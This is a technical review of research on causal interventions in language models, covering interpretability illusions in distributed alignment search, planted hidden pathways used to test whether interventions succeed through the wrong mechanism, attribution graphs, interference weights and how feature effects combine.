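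Makelov and colleagues studied a real case in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching it should reduce the model's preference for the correct name, and a reduction of 100% means the model no longer favors either name. They searched among the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

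| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

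The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next set of weights maps to zero. Layer 8 has many directions that are mapped to zero, because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect among the neurons but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction among the neurons was illusory and the one in the residual stream was genuine.

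Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common because, whenever two parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, the neurons in between are likely to contain one direction that correlates with the message and another that could influence it. They found illusory directions even after replacing the neurons' weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

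Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that this geometry is common but rejected the word "illusion". They regard the geometry as a fact about distributed representations, since nothing keeps natural variation out of directions that later layers ignore. They also argued that the test for illusions wrongly flags genuine directions. In the toy network, they found that patching the h_3 direction without its disconnected part kept only 20% of the effect.

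That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the patch then keeps its whole effect. But with rescaling, the illusory direction passes the test too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and what remains of each direction points along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Either way, the test fails to single out the illusory direction in this network, although it may still be useful where a layer writes to hundreds of dimensions.

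Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from real models weak. The learned direction among the neurons flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, so they concluded that DAS had found nothing relevant there. The model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, as when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Their other experiment, on factual recall, is easier to criticise because they learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

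Another possibility is that the neurons contain two real signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example with the weights (1, −1, ½, ½), where the first two values being weighted are always equal. One input gives the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying only the second value from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, as if the patch had transferred the decision. But without a patch, the first two values cancel and the decision depends on the last two, which the patch did not change. Makelov and colleagues think signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.

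### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to check for such effects without deciding what counts as an illusion. It compares patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training and transfers everything the network computed there. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way.

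Suppose the input moves an activation along (1, 0) and the output depends only on the component along (0, 1). Patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching the direction midway between the two has an effect of +½, and patching the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −½. A search for the largest effect will find the midway direction, even though the network passes nothing from the input to the output.

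Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites in six models of up to a billion parameters. DAS, trained in the usual way, had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they patched the activation together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, so it came largely from the training objective.

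This supports Makelov and colleagues' claim that a search easily finds such effects, and Wu and colleagues' claim that most of them matter little to the answer. It does not show which directions are genuine. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a direction's effect alongside the effect of the whole activation, and not counting the excess as evidence about the network. If the whole activation has no effect, they advise against concluding from DAS that the network uses that site.

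Even patching a whole activation can create an unnatural mixture, because other positions in the sentence keep their old activations. In one 410-million-parameter model, patching two words restored about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input.

### Planting hidden pathways

None of these studies could determine for certain which successes in a real model used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to existing models, then switching the pathways off to see which interventions stopped working. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" for a person such as a king.

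Each planted unit fires only when the activation along some direction exceeds a threshold, which is set slightly above the largest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on all of those prompts, and the models' answers do not change. Liu and Chen gave the pathways four forms: new units, extra input to one existing neuron, extra input spread over 64 neurons, and extra input spread over 128 neurons with each neuron kept within its natural range. The last form is the closest to a forced combination of familiar features, because only the combination of neuron values is unnatural.

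Liu and Chen then tested whether measures could pick out the interventions that gave the right answer only because of a planted pathway. Each score below is the probability that a measure ranks one of these interventions above a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Measure | Pathway pushes neurons out of range | Pathway keeps neurons in range |
|---|---|---|
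| Distance from nearby natural activations (two versions) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to ordinary prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Downstream test, limiting each neuron's range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Downstream test, projecting onto similar natural activations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often misleading. On the pronoun task, in every model, successes through planted pathways were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The measure in the second row, an algorithm that Grant and colleagues proposed, did better on some tasks than others.

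The downstream test records the range of each neuron downstream of the intervention on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then reruns the intervention with those neurons held within their ranges and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A large loss means that the answer depended on unusual activity. The test works well when a pathway drives neurons out of range, as it was designed to detect. For in-range pathways in the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Projecting onto similar natural activations raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but the score was still 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen. Researchers who force two features on together therefore can't assume that the network is using its normal mechanism just because its neurons stay within their usual ranges.

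In the planted models, DAS often used the planted pathways as shortcuts. The more visible pathways accounted for 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns. On agreement, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen also ran a restricted DAS that excluded the direction DAS had found in the original model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. It still changed 8% to 26% of pronoun answers, mostly through planted pathways. High accuracy after a search therefore supports a claim about control, but is weak evidence about the natural mechanism unless someone has checked for shortcuts.

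### How common hidden pathways are in unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways cannot measure how often natural ones occur, so Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if limiting the neurons' ranges removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious, and no successes in Qwen were. Restricted DAS with only one main direction excluded produced 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, none of them suspicious.

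Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When restricted DAS excluded one main direction, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement were suspicious, and when it excluded four, 47 of 155 were. This is about 30% of a small class of successes, since restricted DAS changed only 6% of answers on average. All the suspicious cases involved the last token of the prompt, and they relied on normally active neurons that were outside their usual range, not on normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call them "candidate" cases because no one knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the test itself.

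These results support the claim that standard interventions on simple grammatical tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their natural range. They do not support the broader claim that hidden pathways are rare, because in the planted models the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of successes through the visible pathways but at most 2.6% of successes through in-range pathways.

The test also covers only neurons at the last token, so it could miss effects that run through attention, which lets one token's computation draw on other tokens. In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, about half of DAS's excess over the whole activation ran through changes in attention. Their thousands of anomalous sites are compatible with Liu and Chen's 0.8% because the larger count includes small effects that would not change an answer and covers routes that the neuron test does not examine.

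### Keeping activations natural

One response is to constrain the search to avoid unnatural activations. Liu and Chen tried this in GPT-2 by adding a training penalty for activity in later layers that strays from natural patterns. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but it also reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. Even with the penalty, restricted DAS's remaining successes on the pronoun task still came almost entirely from visible planted pathways, presumably because the search could not use the genuine signal.

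Grant and colleagues instead penalise distance at the site of the intervention. Their *counterfactual latent loss*, which comes from earlier work by Grant, uses a natural target for each patched activation. If the patch should produce the values u and w for two variables, the target h* is the average of natural activations that have those values. With ĥ as the patched activation, the loss is

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

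so it falls as the patched activation approaches the target in position and direction. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of this loss to DAS reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering accuracy.

An artificial task with ten classes arranged on a grid of two features gave more precise results. In this task, the loss replaced the usual DAS objective and applied separately to each feature's subspace. The earth mover's distance along the two features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy went from 0.997 to 0.9988. The new loss also did better when the subspaces were learned from one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes, with larger distances predicting lower accuracy.

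This is evidence that more natural interventions can generalise better, at least in a simple setting. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it is not evidence that such interventions avoid hidden pathways. The planted-pathway results give reason to doubt that they do, since interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one.

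Averages can also be unsuitable targets, as in the small ReLU network. For instance, if a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the average of several days lies inside the circle, where no day is represented.

The method also needs natural examples of the combination that the patch should produce. In the Llama experiment, the existing data contained few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate new inputs. A researcher can do the same for a rare combination of features. But if no input turns "Dallas" on and "Texas" off, she has nothing to average and cannot use this loss to make the experiment more natural.

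## Whether causal graphs over dictionary features survive

Averaging natural activations cannot help with a combination of feature values that no activation can represent. Such combinations matter even if nobody tries to produce one, because the arrows in a causal graph can depend on whether these combinations count as possible.

### Undetermined and idle arrows

For an output Y that equals readout 1, the constraint that the three readouts sum to zero allowed two different graphs. In fact, infinitely many formulas fit. For any number t,

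Y = (1 + t)·r_1 + t·r_2 + t·r_3

agrees with Y = r_1 on every activation, because the terms in t cancel. Setting t to 0 or −1 gives the two earlier graphs, with arrows from feature 1 alone or from features 2 and 3, and any other value gives all three arrows. With n linear readouts of an m-dimensional activation, each output has at least n − m free numbers of this kind. For the large Gemma 2 2B dictionary, that is 63,232, and no experiment on the activation can settle any of them.

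An arrow can also have a definite formula but represent an effect that never occurs. Suppose a later unit fires only when all three readouts are above zero. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the unit gets an arrow from each feature, because switching any one of them changes its output when the other two are on. But the readouts can never all be positive, so the unit never fires. If the modeller adds the sum as a constraint, the unit's output becomes constant and all three arrows disappear.

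A researcher can get definite arrows by using the coefficients as her variables. Adding one unit of feature 1, 2 or 3 then changes Y = r_1 by 1, −0.5 or −0.5 respectively, regardless of the formula she uses for Y. However, the arrows from features 2 and 3 to Y exist only because their directions overlap with that of feature 1. The main methods for building feature graphs also use coefficients as variables, so they avoid undetermined arrows but have to deal with these extra ones.

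### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built graphs for Pythia-70M, a small open model. They trained dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as dimensions and used both the coefficients and the reconstruction errors as nodes. One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared "The teacher" with "The teachers", and scored the model by how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". A feature's effect is the change in this score m when the feature takes the value a′ it has on the other input:

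effect ≈ (rate at which m changes with a) × (a′ − a)

For an arrow from one feature to a later one, they multiply together the change in the earlier feature, the rate at which the later feature responds to the earlier one, and the rate at which the score responds to the later feature.

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the performance. These results support the choice of nodes, but the test does not check the arrows between them. It also sets thousands of nodes to their averages at once, a combination that no sentence produces. Some of the nodes that mattered were reconstruction errors, which have no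 interpretation, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In one case study, a circuit kept small enough to annotate by hand had 86 nodes and preserved 21% of the performance.

### Attribution graphs

To build an attribution graph, Anthropic's researchers first replace part of the language model. Each layer has attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLPs and used it in their place. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

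Running the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations. The resulting model's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but because they built it to match, this is not evidence that it works the same way inside.

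With these parts frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum over earlier nodes. The arrow from source s to target t has the weight

A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st adds up every linear route from the source's output directions to the target's input weights. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its w to "say Austin" is 0.5, for example, it contributes 2 to "say Austin". The whole graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

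Graphs built with attention frozen don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. For example, Haiku answers correctly when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the graphs to cover attention patterns. How strongly one token attends to another depends on products of features, one from each token, so a feature has no effect through a given pair unless its partner is also active.

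Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds the graphs and lets users set features "to arbitrary values", so they can easily force combinations that no input produces.

### Checking the arrows

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as predicted. They usually work with groups of related features, which they call supernodes, and multiply every activation in the group by −1. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Multiplying the feature for "say a word with A in second place" by −1 had only a minor effect on that answer,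 but −5 had a clear effect.

The transcoder never returns a negative activation, so no input sets a feature to −a or −5a, where a is its original positive activation. Setting it to these values also causes more spillover than deleting the feature. Deletion subtracts a times the feature's direction, while changing the activation to −a subtracts 2a times that direction and changing it to −5a subtracts 6a times. Readouts that overlap with the feature therefore move two or six times as far as they would under deletion.

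Some of the checks are also easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct arrows are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment freezes attention and applies the same linear weights that the graph used. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, where feature A excites B and B then excites C. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

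Even so, some results are hard to explain unless the graph has separated real components. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along three main paths, one for the last digit and two for the rough size of the sum at different levels of precision. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The features for rough size barely changed, and the answer stayed in the nineties. The change in the last digit is weaker evidence. An 8 is what 9 + 9 would give, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91.

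Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though this measure ignores whether an effect was positive or negative. When they made the same changes in the frozen replacement and in the original model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more in larger dictionaries. An arrow spanning a few layers is therefore much better supported than a long chain, and adding more features does not seem to fix this.

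### Interference weights

The part of w_st that is the same for every prompt is called a virtual weight. It would be the natural arrow for a general graph, which has to hold for all inputs. However, when two layers both store features in superposition, overlap gives almost every pair of features a nonzero virtual weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the weights that result from this overlap and serve no useful function *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

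The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a simple case. If the network only has to copy each feature, the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. But different features overlap by 0.31 or −0.81, so the weights between them are also nonzero. Of the 25 weights, five belong to the intended circuit and 20 come from overlap.

In this example the useful weights are the largest, so a cutoff would find them. Olah and colleagues built a harder example, a network that carries out a more complicated circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues suggest two definitions that could separate them. One subtracts the weights the network would have if it had enough dimensions for every feature, and the other deletes a weight and checks whether the network's errors increase. Both require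 too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

Whether an overlap counts as interference can also depend on the definition. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia autoencoders, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is useful by the deletion test, even though it exists because the two words share dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper method, which multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

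adjusted weight = V_st × E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

A pair of features that are never active together gets zero, however large its virtual weight. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined such pairs. These arrows have no effect in the trained model, unless the sample missed rare tokens on which both features are active.

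The adjustment assigns zero weight to a real and important connection if one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are never active together. The adjustment also resembles the "effective interference" of Costa and Tolooshams, which is meant to find harmful overlaps. Joint activity shows that the network uses a connection, but not that the connection helps.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight by how much it changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and tested a sample of the weights for whether the change improves the predictions (their helpfulness). The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows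 "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

Large weights can also mislead when their effects are cancelled. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second route, through attention, almost exactly cancels the effect of these weights. An arrow from position to this feature would be correct by the definition of a direct cause, but it would explain almost nothing about when the feature is active.

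Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights increased the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but did not produce a readable graph. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, which suggests over 150 million useful arrows in a very small model. Turner and colleagues think that better features might need fewer arrows, but that a better way of scoring the existing arrows would not help much.

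Measuring helpfulness one weight at a time could miss weights that matter only together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns a ranking of the weights and tests it by deleting all weights below a cutoff at once. In a toy model with 128 features, the remaining weights did better than the complete network, so the method had removed weights that were harmful in combination. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains networks whose weights are mostly zero from the start. According to Turner and colleagues, sparser weights make these networks easier to interpret but less capable, and a replication found that the resulting circuits can misrepresent what the network computes.

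### Claims about a single prompt

Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. A graph for one prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, so it leaves out most of the arrows that have no effect. Restricting graphs to active features may also help defend feature graphs more generally.

Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "smoking caused this patient's cancer". An attribution graph can be read as a set of claims about actual causes. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" then means that "Texas" would have been weaker on this prompt without "Dallas". To test the claim, a researcher changes "Dallas" and holds the other variables at the values they had on the prompt.

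A causal graph for one prompt requires far fewer combinations. In the general graph of 50 on/off variables, a missing arrow had to hold for some 280 trillion settings of the other variables, but here it has to hold for only one. We know that setting is possible because the prompt produced it, and the experiment only needs a combination that differs from it by one change. The objections from dimensions and from missing combinations are therefore both much weaker.

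The defence gives up a lot of generality. Ameisen and colleagues say that the goal is a graph that holds for all inputs, and that their own graphs fall short of it. Even graphs for similar prompts may not share nodes. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

A more serious difficulty is that removing one feature may change the values of the others. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, an activation might contain one unit each of features 1 and 2. An encoder that sets negative readouts to zero returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting feature 1 leaves only f_2, for which the encoder returns (0, 1, 0). The readout for feature 2 has doubled, so any change in the output may be due to feature 2.

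A more careful edit avoids this by moving the activation to (0, 0.58). The raw readouts are then 0, 0.5 and −0.5, which the encoder returns as (0, 0.5, 0), so feature 1 is off and the other two are unchanged. The same approach could work in a large model, because few features are active. With 20 active features in Gemma 2 2B, the researcher has to hold 19 readouts fixed, which leaves 2,285 dimensions for the change. The other 65,516 features only have to stay below their thresholds, though nothing guarantees that they will. The edit also does more than remove the feature's direction, and later layers may respond to the other changes.

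Cross-layer transcoders avoid part of the problem by design. Their features read from the residual stream before the MLP and write after it, so removing one cannot disturb the readouts of others at the same layer and token. Removing it can still disturb later features, but the graph then has an arrow for that effect. The arrow correctly identifies a cause even if the effect comes from overlap between features. It therefore belongs in an explanation of why the model gave a particular answer, but it may mislead someone looking for a mechanism that recurs on other prompts.

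Causes with backups, like the groups of genes that take over from each other, are another difficulty. The standard solution is to remove the first cause while holding the backup at its actual value, which is off. But the two may never both be off naturally, so testing even a claim about one prompt can require forcing that combination.

This happens in real models such as GPT-2 small, where certain attention heads copy the correct name into sentences like the one about Mary and John, and backup heads take over if those fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven primary and backup heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct name, initially 2.57, by 1.30. Removing each head separately lowered it by a total of only 0.67, and removing just the primary heads lowered it by about 0.28. For random sets of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly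 the joint effect.

Dictionary features seem to have a similar problem to attention heads. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's persona, found that deleting one feature rarely changed behaviour the researchers already knew was tied to it. The paper's likely explanations are that several features carry the same information and that the model recovers the missing information from other tokens. Grouping features into supernodes helps with the duplication but makes the variables coarser.

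Sometimes the cause of an output is a feature that stayed inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, so a researcher has to suspect that these features matter and add them manually.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such limits explicit by defining an explanation as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions, if it predicts their effects to within a stated tolerance. The model must have encountered the altered states in training, and edits to a concept must stay within that concept's observed range. An attribution graph could meet this kind of standard for small changes around one prompt, but multiplying a feature by −5 would fall outside the allowed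 family.

### Changing several features at once

Testing one feature at a time cannot show whether the effects combine as the graph predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) deleted groups of features linked to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, deleting nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The damage therefore depended on which features were deleted, but the experiment did not test the causal arrows between them.

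Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how the effects of dictionary features combine. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets, leaving the rest of the activation fixed. They measured the output for 384 subsets and used 256 of them to fit two models to predict the output. One adds up a separate effect for each feature, and the other also has a term for each pair. They compared how well the two models ranked the remaining 128 subsets, for six tasks in each of three language models. In another experiment, they combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its responses to exam questions.

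| What they changed together | Rank correlation, separate effects only | Rank correlation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, removed (average of 18 settings) | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering directions, added | 0.587 | 0.779 |

When features were removed, their separate effects were nearly sufficient, which supports reading a graph as an account of one prompt. Including pairs still improved the ranking in all 18 settings, and did better than including the same number of randomly chosen triples. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features with other directions spanning the same space, the separate effects explained less in every setting. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share of the variation rose from about 2% to 12%. Dictionary features are therefore better variables than arbitrary directions, at least for this purpose.

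Ma and colleagues estimated each feature's effect in the additive model from subsets in which about half of the features were missing, so it is an average over many combinations of the other features. A graph usually reports the effect of removing a feature from the intact prompt, which could be different, as it is for attention heads with backups.

Additivity also doesn't show that features act separately. If the output is a linear function of the activation, the effects of removing features add up exactly, however much their directions overlap. In the three-direction example, when Y equals readout 1, removing a unit of feature 2 always raises Y by 0.5. This effect is additive even though it is due entirely to overlap.

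Separate effects predicted the steering results much less well, leaving 64% of the variation in the model's responses unexplained. Adding pairs reduced this only to 39%. The two experiments used different features and tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed only to steering moving the activation further from its natural state. The removal experiments give more direct evidence that the size of the change matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, separate effects ranked the subsets more accurately in eight of the nine settings.
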